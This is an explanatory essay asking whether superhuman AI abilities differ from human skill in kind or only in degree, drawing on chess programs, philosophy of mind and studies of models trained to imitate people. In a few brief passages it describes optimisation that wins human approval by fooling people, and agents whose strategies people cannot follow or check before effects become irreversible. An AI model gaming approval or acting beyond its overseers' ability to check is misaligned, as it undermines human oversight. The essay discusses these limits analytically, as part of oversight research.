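# Do Superhuman AI Abilities Differ in Kind from Human-Like Performance?

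## What would make a superhuman ability different in kind?

Superhuman performance in artificial intelligence (AI) means results better than those of the best people on the same task. Computers have long had it in arithmetic. They reached it in chess in the 1990s, in the board game Go in the 2010s, and since then in a growing number of scientific and mathematical tasks. In some cases, the machine seems to extend what people already do by taking familiar steps faster, more often or with fewer mistakes. In others, it uses a process no person could carry out, such as playing millions of games against itself. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether these abilities differ from human skill in kind or only in degree, partly because they mean different things by "kind".

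The quality of a result is separate from the method used to reach it. *Isn't there something special about humans that mere machines could never emulate?* (If Anyone Builds It) points out that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that defeated world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, found its winning moves in a very different way from Kasparov. Much weaker chess programs also chose their moves in ways unlike a human player's, and they lost. A human-like method is a procedure whose steps a person or an organised group could carry out in a feasible time, and a non-imitable process is one that no person or group could carry out in such a time. Both definitions include groups because people do much of their hardest work together. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of firms that employ people and machines, also compares AI with both the best individual in each field and the mixes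 of ability that a firm with only human employees could attain.

The words "in a feasible time" matter because a person with enough paper and patience could, in principle, carry out any computer program by following its steps. Alan Turing did this in 1951, when he worked out by hand the moves of a chess program he had designed. If possibility in principle were the standard, every computer process would count as human-like. Possibility in practice takes account of lifetimes, attention and the number of people available. The boundary is unclear between a decade of work by a large laboratory, which is feasible, and a century of work by a million people, which is not. Machines also have practical limits. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study of AI beyond the human level, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) observe that provably perfect chess would require searching every possible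 game, which is too much even for very advanced computers, although programs play superbly without doing so.

### How AI systems acquire their abilities

Imitation learning trains a system to reproduce or predict what people did. Developers collect records of human behaviour, such as the moves of strong chess players or a large part of the text on the internet. The system receives the beginning of a record and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. An algorithm then adjusts the system's internal numbers to make the actual continuation a little more probable. This reduces a penalty, usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the system gave to the actual continuation. For example, a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. Training on trillions of words in this way produces a base model, a language model trained only to predict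 text.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding outcomes, whatever steps led to them. The system attempts a task, a program or a person scores the result, and the training algorithm makes the choices that preceded a high score more likely next time. This requires a way to score solutions, but no examples of good ones. Developers of language models usually apply reinforcement learning after imitation. They give a base model problems whose answers a program can check, and reward successful attempts. Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training, which often combine such tasks with carefully selected data, have begun to use as much computing power as the initial text prediction, or more. Self-play is reinforcement learning in which a system improves by playing against copies of itself, so its opponent gets stronger as it does.

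Search need not involve any learning. A program considers the possible actions, then the possible replies to each, and so on, and picks the action with the best prospects. The number of possibilities grows quickly. A typical chess position allows about 35 legal moves, so looking three moves ahead for each side means considering 35⁶, or about 1.8 billion, sequences. Brute-force search therefore fails in nearly every realistic task, and Genewein and colleagues attribute the breakthroughs to methods that narrow the search. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, combines search with self-play. A neural network proposes promising moves and estimates who is winning, and search uses this output to look ahead and find a better move than the network's first choice. Training then adjusts the network to propose that better move straight away, and the improved network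 guides the next round of search.

### Four tests

"Different in kind" can mean at least four things, each of which gives a test for a particular ability. Origin is whether the ability came from human examples and know-how or from another source, such as trial and error. Imitability is whether people could carry out the process in practice. Comprehensibility is whether people can understand why the result is right. Checkability is whether people can establish that the result is right by any means, including a machine they have good reason to trust. An ability that stays within human reach on all four tests differs from human ability only in degree. Three cases that don't involve modern AI illustrate these tests.

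| Test | Pocket calculator | Vote among a thousand doctors | Complete table of chess endgames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Human arithmetic, which engineers built in | The doctors' training and experience | Calculation from the rules of chess, without human games |
| Imitability | Yes, slowly, with pencil and paper | Yes, since people carry it out | No, not in a feasible time |
| Comprehensibility | Yes | Mostly: each doctor can give reasons, but the total has no reasoning of its own | Short wins yes, the longest wins no |
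| Checkability | Yes, by repeating the sum | Yes, though often only later, from further tests or the course of the illness | Yes, with a second program; by hand only for short wins |

*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) classes the pocket calculator as a "savant", a computing system that greatly exceeds people in only one or a few domains. The calculator is far better than the best mental arithmetician, but the difference is one of degree on all four tests. The doctors' vote is a thought experiment in which the majority diagnoses more accurately than the best single doctor, as can happen when doctors make different mistakes. The vote is superhuman compared with any one doctor, but it is ordinary human work for an organised group of doctors.

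The endgame table differs from the other cases. It lists every position with up to seven pieces on the board and gives the result under perfect play, which a program finds by working backwards from checkmate. Each step is easy because the program only has to check whether some legal move leads to a position it has already settled. But there are about 424 trillion positions with exactly seven pieces. If a million people each settled one position every ten seconds, without rest, they would need about 134 years. Some wins take more than five hundred moves, far beyond what any player can find or explain.

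So the table passes the test of checkability but fails the test of imitability, and other combinations are easy to find. Nobody could split a suitably chosen 400-digit number into its two prime factors by hand, but anyone patient enough can multiply the factors to confirm the answer. A formal proof, written in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step, may be certain but too long for anyone to understand. Base models' abilities are human in origin, since they come from human writing, but a person could not imitate the computation. A model with 100 billion internal numbers performs roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations for each word it produces, which would take a person more than 6,000 years at one operation a second.

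This last example also shows a difficulty with imitability. A language model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer, may consist of steps that any student could follow, even though the underlying arithmetic is far too long to do by hand. Nobody could calculate by hand what the neurons in a child's brain do during a simple sum, either. Whether a process counts as imitable therefore depends on the level at which it is described. The written steps are the right level only if they actually lead to the answer, and we need evidence to establish that for a given model.

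### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the best-known division of superhuman intelligence in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about intellects that far exceed people in virtually every domain. He distinguishes three forms, and *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) reproduces his definitions. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing system across many general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

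Only the quality form would differ in kind from human ability. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) describes the three forms as a faster human, a group of humans, and a system that does what humans can't. *FAQ*, a mailing-list guide to superintelligence, argues by analogy that because a dog's brain would not equal a human brain however much it was sped up, there might be intellects that no human brain could match at any speed. The analogy is suggestive but incomplete, because people, unlike dogs, can follow written instructions for a procedure they do not understand. Whether some ideas are nevertheless beyond every human mind is a separate dispute.

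The forms are also less distinct than their definitions suggest. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, describes the quality form as able to do intellectual tasks that humans "just can't in practice". But humans also can't in practice do a task that takes many lifetimes, and speed alone would make that task possible. The summary adds Bostrom's point that the three forms differ in their direct reach, the tasks that each is good at, but have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually lead to the others. A fast enough mind of the human type might design a mind of higher quality, in which case a difference in degree would later produce a difference in kind.

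Calling a difference one of degree also presupposes a scale. *AI as IA* (2025) notes that explanations of superintelligence typically start from general human intelligence and treat the "super" version as more of the same. Genewein and colleagues make the scale explicit with a measure that averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks, giving simpler tasks more weight. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that any such weighting is arbitrary. They expect AI to be "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and worse than people at others, so that it can't be ranked as a whole above or below them. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, find this disagreement throughout the field. Realists regard intelligence as one universal capacity,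 while pluralists regard it as many capacities that resist comparison. When larger models score better, realists see progress along a scale and pluralists see improvement on particular benchmarks. The four tests avoid much of this disagreement because they apply to one ability at a time and don't require ranking whole minds.

### When a difference in degree is enough

A process can be non-imitable even when nothing in it is mysterious. For example, a task could have about 32 billion steps, each easy enough for a child to do in ten seconds. A person working without rest would need 10,000 years to finish it. Helpers wouldn't make it faster if each step depended on the one before. A computer that performed a billion steps a second would finish in 32 seconds.

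*On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes a passage in which Bostrom applies the same reasoning to whole minds. A mind running at 10,000 times human speed could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day and finish the 10,000-year task in less than four days.

If the steps do not depend on one another, however, 10,000 people could divide them up and finish in a year. This is one reason Genewein and colleagues set a high standard for superintelligence. A system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, or at least 100,000 years of individual work. They find it hard to deny that millions of human-level systems, each running far faster than a person, would meet that standard, even if none were cleverer than a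 person.

Greater speed and numbers help little with some problems. If the number of possibilities doubles with each element added to a problem, a millionfold increase in speed lets brute force handle only about twenty more elements, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million. Progress on such problems usually comes from a better method or a good approximation. Speed and numbers can take an ability out of human reach, but how much they help depends on the task.

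The answer matters for prediction, testing and oversight. *an anthropomorphic ai dilemma* presents two possible difficulties for prediction: if AI works internally as people do, it would be easy to scale up, so its progress could be very fast; if it works differently, it would be hard to understand and its effects hard to foresee. Testers usually compare a system's answers with those of human experts, but this method stops working once no expert does better. If AI is also strange in Chilson and Schwitzgebel's sense, a high score on one type of task is weak evidence of ability on others, and a foolish mistake does not prove general weakness. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government assume that those who govern and those they govern have roughly comparable minds. People who cannot follow a system's reasons might still trust its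 track record, but only while they can tell good results from bad ones for themselves. Scalable oversight, the study of methods that let people judge work they could not do or could not judge unaided, is an attempt to preserve that ability.

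## Are there ideas that no human mind could grasp?

If some ideas were beyond every human mind, an AI system that relied on them would differ from people in kind on the test of comprehensibility, and no amount of time or teaching would enable people to understand those ideas. The physicist David Deutsch argues that no such ideas exist, while the philosophers Colin McGinn and Thomas Nagel argue that some do. Both sides accept that human brains are finite, but they disagree about whether people are limited only in memory and speed, which tools can extend, or also lack the means to form certain concepts.

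### What a person can compute by hand

The case against unreachable ideas starts with Alan Turing's work in the 1930s. A "computer" was then a person who did calculations for a living, and Turing wanted an exact account of what such a person could do by following rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) calls this kind of procedure an "effective method" and gives four conditions for it. The method consists of a finite number of exact instructions, and it produces the result in a finite number of steps if followed without error. A person could in principle carry it out with only paper and pencil, and would need no insight or ingenuity. Turing's thesis is that a simple abstract device, the Turing machine, can compute anything that an effective method can. The converse is easy to show, because a Turing machine's program is itself a list of instructions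 that a person could follow.

Turing also described a universal machine, which can do the work of any other Turing machine given a description of it. Ordinary digital computers are universal in this sense, apart from their limited memory. So is a person with enough paper, who could in principle work through any computer program by hand, given enough patience. People and machines also share some limits. In 1936 Turing and the logician Alonzo Church each proved that no effective method can decide, for every formula in a standard system of logic, whether the formula is provable, and a faster computer does not change that.

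In practice, even simple effective methods soon become too long to carry out by hand. The encyclopedia's example is the truth-table test, which shows whether a logical formula holds in every case. Each extra variable doubles the work, so the test is unworkable for more than a few variables. Turing's result therefore shows little about imitability. It is relevant to comprehensibility only if being able to compute something means being able to understand it.

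### People as universal explainers

Deutsch takes that further step in his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, arguing that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be explained. In a 2022 interview, *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why AI would be no more fundamentally intelligent than people. Deutsch replied that the brain can run any program, subject to limits of speed and memory, and that technology can extend both. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, he said, people can use it to speed up their own thinking.

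Deutsch argues that if some minds had special hardware for ideas that human brains cannot represent, that hardware would itself be a kind of computer. Neurons communicate by electrical and chemical signals, so an artificial device that computed the right signals could supply the part that human brains lack.

This reply allows the person to change a great deal. Someone with a brain implant for a new type of concept might understand things that nobody can today. Deutsch counts this as human understanding, but an opponent could reasonably call it the understanding of a different mind. His thesis is therefore compatible with the view that present-day human brains cannot grasp certain ideas. The abilities of present-day brains matter more for anyone judging an AI system's work in the near future, because nobody has such an implant.

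Deutsch also made an argument to Patel that doesn't depend on implants. He said that anyone who claims something is impossible must explain why, and that an appeal to humility isn't enough. Mathematicians have such an explanation for undecidable propositions, but even undecidability doesn't make a subject impossible to understand. For example, if the laws of physics contained a function whose values nobody could calculate, physicists could still write it as f(x) and study its properties. This argument is a good reason to distrust vague talk of mysteries, but it doesn't show that people could explain every limit on their understanding. Deutsch accepts that his thesis is philosophical and that no experiment could refute it.

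Patel also asked whether differences between people limit what some of them can learn, such as quantum computing. He said that 21 to 24 per cent of Americans score at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, where they cannot find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch thought that so large a group could not have defective brain hardware. In his view they lack knowledge and a culture that would supply it, much as an English speaker may never want Mandarin enough to make the effort to learn it. Patel answered that identical twins raised in different families have very similar IQ scores, with a correlation of about 0.8, which suggests that inherited differences matter. Deutsch suspected that the twins' families treated them alike in ways that nobody had measured.

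Patel's explanation of the twins is simpler, but it does not refute universality. People who inherit a slower rate of learning might still understand everything eventually. The explanation does count against a practical version of universality, since a person who would need three hundred years to learn quantum computing could not learn it in a lifetime.

### The comparison with chimpanzees

In online discussions of AI, some people argue that the last difference in kind between minds is the one between animals and humans. On this view, somewhere between honeybees and people, brains became able to learn any procedure a computer can carry out, given time and aids such as pen and paper. An ant's nervous system might also support any computation in theory, but nobody can teach an ant to use it that way. People can learn to, and they came up with the idea themselves. Later minds might have far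 more memory, attention and speed, but they would gain nothing comparable to language or mathematics, according to this argument.

Turing precisely defined a universal machine and proved that it could imitate all the others. Nobody has done the same for a universal learner. Without a definition, it is hard to say whether every adult is a universal learner or only those who could master advanced physics. If universality comes in degrees, some other mind could have more of it than people do.

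The comparison with chimpanzees can also support the opposite conclusion. Deutsch told Patel that the astronomer Martin Rees thinks extraterrestrials might understand things that people can't, just as people understand quantum mechanics and apes don't. A human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts. If that modest change made science possible, another might make possible an equally large advance. The fact that people can't imagine this advance is weak evidence against it, because chimpanzees presumably can't imagine science either.

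The writer Sam Harris (2016), in *Surviving the Cosmos*, put a similar comparison to Deutsch, who guessed that a chimpanzee's brain could hold the knowledge needed to learn language and form explanations, if surgeons could somehow put it there. On this view, the chimpanzee's hardware is good enough, but it lacks the right program. Nobody can test this at present. Harris observed that, on Deutsch's view, people have "just barely crossed the finish line into infinity", and asked him to imagine that everyone with an IQ above 100 had died in 1850 and all later generations had an IQ of 100. Those people would probably never have discovered the theory of computation, and would not have known that they had missed it. Deutsch replied that most of human history was like this. People had the capacity for science for many thousands of years, but their cultures prevented them from using it.

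The history supports Deutsch up to a point. Humans produced quantum theory with much the same brains they had before they invented writing, so a long failure to understand something is poor evidence of a permanent limit. But the speed of this change suggests that people began to build civilisations almost as soon as some of them were clever enough. If so, humans are probably near the bottom of the range of minds that can do science, and much more capable minds may be possible, even if they would differ from ours only in degree.

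### Cognitive closure

Colin McGinn's 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* precisely defines the idea of a permanent limit on understanding. A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to grasp that property or theory. For example, monkeys are closed to the property of being an electron, although electrons are real. McGinn sees no reason to expect human minds, which are also products of biology, to be open to everything.

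McGinn's main example is consciousness. He assumes that some natural property of the brain explains it, and argues that people cannot form a concept of that property. Through introspection, people are aware of their experiences but not of how those experiences depend on the brain. Through observation of the brain, they find objects and processes in space, and McGinn thinks that no spatial arrangement could make the link understandable. He also argues that people cannot infer the property from what they observe. Scientists introduce new concepts to explain their data, and he holds that purely physical data never require an explanation that mentions consciousness.

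McGinn distinguishes relative closure, where some other type of mind could solve the problem, from absolute closure, where no possible mind could. Arithmetic is only relatively closed to armadillos, since humans can do it. He leaves open which kind applies to consciousness, but says much greater general intelligence would not be enough to solve the problem. Our descendants could have enormous frontal lobes and still fail if they formed their concepts by perception and introspection. A mind that succeeded would have to form them in another way, perhaps as people do in pure mathematics. McGinn's argument is therefore relevant to the test of origin as well as the test of comprehensibility. Because language models learn from human writing, it gives little reason to think that making them larger would be enough to escape human limits. A system that formed its concepts without human examples would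 be more likely to escape them.

In *The Brain and its Boundaries*, a hostile review of McGinn's book on consciousness, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) objected to the comparison with monkeys. A monkey cannot understand questions about electrons, let alone the answers, and so it "isn't baffled, not even a little bit". People do understand the questions about consciousness. Dennett asked for an example of a creature that definitely understands a question but could never understand its answer. McGinn had mentioned children, who often recognise a problem before they can formulate a solution, but children can come to understand the solution as they grow up.

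The longest chess endgames may be a better example. A player can understand the question of why White wins a certain position in more than five hundred moves, and can check in a complete table that White does win. But the only full explanation may be a vast tree of moves and replies that no player could keep in mind. Dennett could answer that there is no further idea for any mind, human or not, to grasp, because the tree is the whole explanation. An opponent could reply that a mind able to survey the whole tree at once would see why White wins as easily as people see a checkmate in two.

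Nagel (1974), in *What is it like to be a bat?*, gave a different reason to believe in unreachable facts. Most bats perceive the world by echolocation. A person who imagines having webbed arms and hanging upside down in an attic learns only what it would be like for a person to behave as a bat does, not what it is like for the bat. Nagel concluded that there may be facts that people could never represent, even if the species lasted forever, because human minds cannot form the necessary concepts. He compared people to Martians who study humans but cannot conceive of human experience. The Martians would be wrong to infer that there was nothing specific to conceive. Dennett rejected this argument too. According to The Ethics Centre's *What is it like to be a bat?*, he held that the most important features of a bat's consciousness can be observed from outside.

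Even if Nagel is right, his conclusion applies to a narrow class of facts. He accepted that human scientists face no comparable obstacle when they study a bat's nervous system, and that a Martian without sight could understand lightning as a physical event. Likewise, different kinds of minds can understand a chess move or a mathematical proof. So people might fully understand an AI system's results even if it had experiences that no person could imagine.

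### Following the steps and grasping the whole

The case for universality is weakest when it moves from computing to understanding. In the philosopher John Searle's 1980 thought experiment, the Chinese room, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook for manipulating the characters. The answers are as good as a native speaker's. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Many critics replied that the whole system of person, rulebook and notes understands Chinese, but both sides can agree that the person does not. Similarly, someone who spent millions of years working through a superhuman program by hand would arrive at its answers but might have no idea why they were right.

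Defenders of human understanding can reply that it usually falls somewhere between blind rule-following and complete grasp. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, separate representational access, an accurate theory of something, from imaginative understanding, an intuitive grasp of that theory. Quantum mechanics gives physicists the first, since its predictions are extremely accurate, but they still find the theory hard to make sense of. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, had already used this distinction against McGinn. They argued that bafflement about consciousness does not show that people could never state the correct theory, because they might state it and still be unable to grasp it.

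Boudry and colleagues' examples include the tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. Mathematicians can describe it exactly, though perhaps nobody can picture it. A cube has 8 corners and 12 edges, and moving it in a fourth direction, at right angles to the other three, produces a tesseract. The cube's starting and finishing positions give 16 corners and 24 edges, and each of the original 8 corners traces another edge as it moves, which makes 32 edges. Anyone who follows this knows why there are 32, even without picturing the shape. That is more than representational access, and it seems enough to pass the test of comprehensibility. An AI system's ideas could therefore pass the test even if nobody could visualise them.

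Representational access to a theory may be enough for people to check it. Physicists can test the predictions of quantum mechanics whether or not they find the theory intuitive. So even if some problems are closed to human minds in McGinn's sense, people might still be able to confirm an answer that came from another kind of mind.

### Memory, notation and time

Arguments about closure often concern a single brain without any tools. Dennett pointed out that such a brain probably cannot do even long division, which people manage with pencil and paper. Boudry and colleagues add that groups can understand what none of their members could alone. The scientific community understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, for example, though probably no single physicist does. Boudry and colleagues see no definite limit to what people can achieve by combining tools and minds, and expect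 research to become slower and more expensive before it reaches any such limit. They also argue that anyone who declares a problem permanently mysterious should show that no possible combination of aids would bring people closer to a solution. Almost nobody could show this, but that does not prove there is no limit.

Notation and chunking are the most important aids for ideas that are too large to keep in mind. People can attend to only about four unrelated items at once, but they get around this limit by treating a familiar group of items as a single chunk. An experienced chess player sees a castled king where a beginner sees a king, a rook and three pawns. Chunks can contain other chunks, so a person can work with a very large structure a few parts at a time.

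This only works if the structure has patterns, and a counting argument shows that most possible structures have too few. There are 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ strings that are more than ten digits shorter. Each shorter string can describe only one of the originals, so fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten digits, whatever notation people invent. Scientific theories are not random strings, and the success of physics shows that much of nature has a short description. But some explanations might be much shorter than the facts they explain and still be too long for any person to hold in mind at once, and nobody knows how common these are.

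Time imposes a similar limit. Suppose a theory made sense only to someone who had absorbed ten billion words of earlier work. A person who read 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would need nearly 230 years to read them all. A thousand people could divide the reading and finish in about three months, but each would know only a thousandth of it. If good summaries were enough to connect the parts, the group could understand the theory much as physicists understand the discovery of the Higgs boson. If the theory depended on connections between details that every summary left out, the group might have the correct theory, and even be able to test it, without anyone understanding why it was true. Deutsch could still say that people with longer lives and larger memories would understand it. The limit would then be one of degree, but people alive today would still be unable to understand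 the theory.

### Strategies that rest on unknown facts

People can also fail to understand something only because they lack a fact. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain if people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds. A strong chess program is uncontainable on the board for a novice, although the novice knows that it will not knock the board over. A perfect player of noughts and crosses is containable, because people can play that game perfectly too. An uncontainable agent need not be cleverer than people overall, since it may only be searching among possibilities that they find hard to explore.

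In the strong form, the agent uses facts that people do not know, so they would not recognise a winning strategy even if they saw it in advance. Yudkowsky's example is a sketch of an air conditioner, shown to people in the 11th century who want to cool a house. They would understand a plan to bring cold water from the river, but the sketch would mean nothing to them because they did not know that a fluid absorbs heat when it evaporates at low pressure and releases it when a pump compresses it.

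This is different from closure in McGinn's sense. A person in the 11th century could have learned how an air conditioner works with a good teacher and some equipment, because the obstacle was missing knowledge. Such strategies are incomprehensible only until somebody explains them. Whether people can check them also depends on timing. People in the 11th century could not have told from the sketch that the machine would work, but they could have felt the room get cooler once it was running. That check is good enough for an air conditioner, which people can switch off. It is much less useful for a plan whose effects take years to appear or cannot be undone, because people would need to understand the relevant facts before agreeing to it. Experiments have begun to measure how much people can learn when they are taught concepts from machines.

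## How can systems built from human methods outperform people?

A system that learns only by imitating people can still do better than every person it learned from. In *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2023) names five ways this can happen. An imitator can average out people's errors (noise), answer each question as a specialist would (specialization), and combine facts that no single person knows all of (interpolation). It may also find patterns that people missed in their own records (priors), or use judgements that people make but can't explain (tacit knowledge).

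Cunningham also sets out several standards for beating humans. A system might make smaller errors than people do on average, which is a low standard, or smaller errors than the best single person. The strictest standard compares the system on each question with the person who answers it best. Cunningham thinks systems can easily meet every standard except the strictest through averaging and specialization. Meeting the strictest would take one of the other three mechanisms.

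### Averaging out errors

Suppose people vote on a yes-or-no question, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority is right about 65 per cent of the time with three voters, 75 per cent with eleven, and 98 per cent with 101. But if all 101 voters make the same errors, the majority is right only 60 per cent of the time, the same as a single voter.

Real groups usually fall between these extremes. Suppose a common misconception misleads everyone on one question in five, while on the rest each person is independently right 75 per cent of the time. Each person still scores 60 per cent overall. The majority vote gets nearly all of the questions without the misconception right, so it scores about 80 per cent, and adding voters would not raise that score.

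Training an imitator matches its probabilities to how often people give each answer. If it then picks answers at random with those probabilities, it makes people's mistakes about as often as they do, instead of always giving the majority answer. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transcendence* that even a perfect imitator of this kind cannot beat its best source if each source is equally likely to have answered each question. Its expected score is the average of the sources' scores, which can't exceed the highest of them.

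The imitator can do better if it favours the most probable answers. Developers control this with a setting called temperature. The usual method raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to one. For example, if 40 per cent of players choose a good chess move and 20 per cent choose each of three blunders, the imitator plays the good move 40 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 it does so 57 per cent of the time, and at 0.1 more than 99 per cent. Near zero, it almost always gives the most common answer, which is the one that would win a vote among the players.

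Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess by training neural networks to predict the next move in written records of human games from the website Lichess. One network was trained only on games between players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The networks were never given the rules or shown a board. Each then played 300 games against weakened versions of Stockfish, a leading chess program, and lost a game if it could not produce a legal move in five attempts. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks with limits of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500.

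Most of this gain came from a small number of positions. The lower temperature raised the first network's estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. Weak players often make reasonable moves until they blunder at a critical moment. If they blunder in different ways, the most common move is often sound.

The network trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its training games were too alike. They measured how much players' moves varied in common positions and found less variety as the rating limit rose, so there were fewer individual errors to cancel out. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on three networks, and the measurement left out most of the middle game because positions there rarely repeat.

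A rating of 1500 is also far below that of the best human players, so the networks outperformed the players they learned from without reaching superhuman performance. Zhang and colleagues say their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts. The improvement is one of degree, because a panel of the same weak players could get much the same benefit by voting on each move.

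### Combining what different people know

Later work tested the other ways of pooling knowledge. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a world of fictional people and places, then had simulated experts write short texts about it. Because the facts were fictional, a language model could learn them only from these texts. In an averaging experiment, each of 100 experts knew 20 per cent of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest. The model answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly. Most experts were wrong about any given fact, but their wrong answers varied, so the true answer was usually the most common.

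Specialization can work even when most people share a misconception. Abreu and colleagues gave each expert only 1 or 10 per cent of the facts and made experts write more often about subjects they knew. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was close to perfect. For two experts, they proved that the model can beat both only if, on the whole, the expert who is better on a question also writes about it more. Cunningham gives cases where the opposite may be true. The people who write most about conspiracy theories may be the least accurate, and a model that answers questions about insects like an entomologist will also answer questions about astrology like an astrologer.

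Interpolation produces answers that none of the sources had. In one of Cunningham's examples, with numbers added here, Ann and Ben want to know the values of x, y and z. Ann has learned that x + y + z = 8 and x − y + z = 4, so she can work out that y is 2. Ben has learned that x + y + z = 8 and x + y − z = 6, so he can work out that z is 1. Neither can work out x − y − z. A system that learns from both can work out that x is 5, and therefore that x − y − z is 2.

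Language models combine different experts' knowledge less reliably than the algebra suggests. Abreu and colleagues asked their model questions that required two facts, each known to a different expert. The model learned nearly all the single facts but answered only 34 per cent of the combined questions correctly, compared with 20 per cent for a simple guessing rule. When it could write down the intermediate fact first, which made each step a question that some expert could have answered, its accuracy rose above 60 per cent.

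Ann and Ben could also solve their problem by talking to each other, so people can easily handle a small case of interpolation, but larger cases might be beyond them. If a million people each knew one useful fact, it would take just under two years without rest for every pair to have a one-minute conversation, and about 950,000 years for every group of three to do the same. A system that holds all the facts in one place doesn't need these conversations, so it could find combinations that no organised group would have time to look for, even though anyone could follow a particular combination once it was found.

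### Patterns and judgements that people cannot state

A language model could learn something from human writing that no human writer knew. Cunningham imagines a model whose training text includes many astronomical observations with a regular cycle that no astronomer has noticed. If a user asks where Venus will be on 16 June, the model may repeat the astronomers' mistaken prediction. If the user instead gives it the start of an observation record, "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", the model may complete the sentence correctly, because the records follow the real cycle.

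Cunningham knew of no clear case in which a language model had done this. The best precedent he gives comes from research going back to the 1950s, which found that basic statistical formulas made better clinical judgements than experts when there were only a few pieces of evidence to weigh.

People have tacit knowledge when they can recognise something but can't produce or explain it. Many people, for example, can tell which of two summaries is better without being able to write either. Developers can train a model on these judgements and then search for text that the model rates highly. Cunningham cites an experiment in which people preferred summaries produced this way to human-written ones 70 per cent of the time, though he warns that the human writers may not have been aiming at the same standard. This method goes beyond strict imitation because the system learns what people approve of,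 not what they write. However, the search can also find text that wins approval only by fooling people.

### Splitting a question among many workers

Groups of people also outperform individuals by dividing up work, and the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed building powerful AI systems the same way. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique, describes the proposal's two steps. In amplification, a person with a hard question gets help from many copies of a simple AI agent. The person can split the question into easier ones, give these to the copies and combine their answers. In distillation, developers train a new agent to do quickly what the person and the copies did together. The person then works with many copies of the new agent, and the cycle repeats. AlphaZero's training alternates between search and learning in a similar way.

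If the person used ten copies each time and distillation lost nothing, the first new agent would do the work of 11 workers, the second that of 111 and the third that of 1,111. After ten rounds the figure would exceed 11 billion, more than the number of people alive. A person might be able to do each piece of the work, but no organised group could do all of it.

Yudkowsky doubted that hard intellectual work divides up so neatly. In a written exchange with Christiano, he imagined workers who start out knowing only arithmetic, work for one day and can learn algebra by the end of it. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that takes calculus to understand. He thought they could succeed only by following instructions that none of them understood, like the person in the Chinese room. Christiano replied that even people with little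 time each would eventually reach good enough answers to the questions that matter. He thought the two disagreed about how far thinking can be broken into parts, and wanted to settle the question with experiments on simple tasks.

Yudkowsky next objected that amplification has no outside standard of success. A Go program can keep improving because the rules determine who won. But if a program gets a little better by thinking longer and then reaches a plateau, a second program trained to copy the results of that longer thinking will not get past the plateau. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he did not consider this a serious limit. They disagree partly about how good human thought would become with unlimited time, which nobody can observe.

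Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed that exact imitation is very difficult. Yudkowsky pointed out that it would be harder to build a program that played Go exactly like Shusaku, a 19th-century Japanese master, than one that could beat him. Christiano accepted this and said that his proposal did not depend on perfect copies. The discussion below *Just Imitate Humans?* (2019), a post proposing to run many fast copies of human imitators, gives one reason for the difficulty. An imitator has to reproduce people's biases, memories and typical mistakes even when these are irrelevant to the task, while a system trained by reward can ignore them. The post's author replied that any system acting in the human world must model people too, but conceded that chess doesn't require this.

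Recent experiments with small models suggest that distillation is unpredictable. In *Compete Then Collaborate* (2026), researchers trained two coding models to imitate solutions by stronger AI systems. Both got worse, and the smaller one's score fell from 76.7 per cent to between 69.3 and 74.0, depending on the teacher. Training by reward on the same problems raised a model's score on harder, competition-style problems from 5.9 to a peak of 8.8 per cent, although this may amount to only a few more solved problems. *A Stronger Teacher Within* (2026) reports better results from training a model with guidance from a stronger version of itself. Three of the four models tested slightly surpassed their teachers in both mathematics and coding. One, for example, scored 59.3 in mathematics to its teacher's 57.2. The researchers suggest that this happened because the training let the student explore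 as well as match the teacher.

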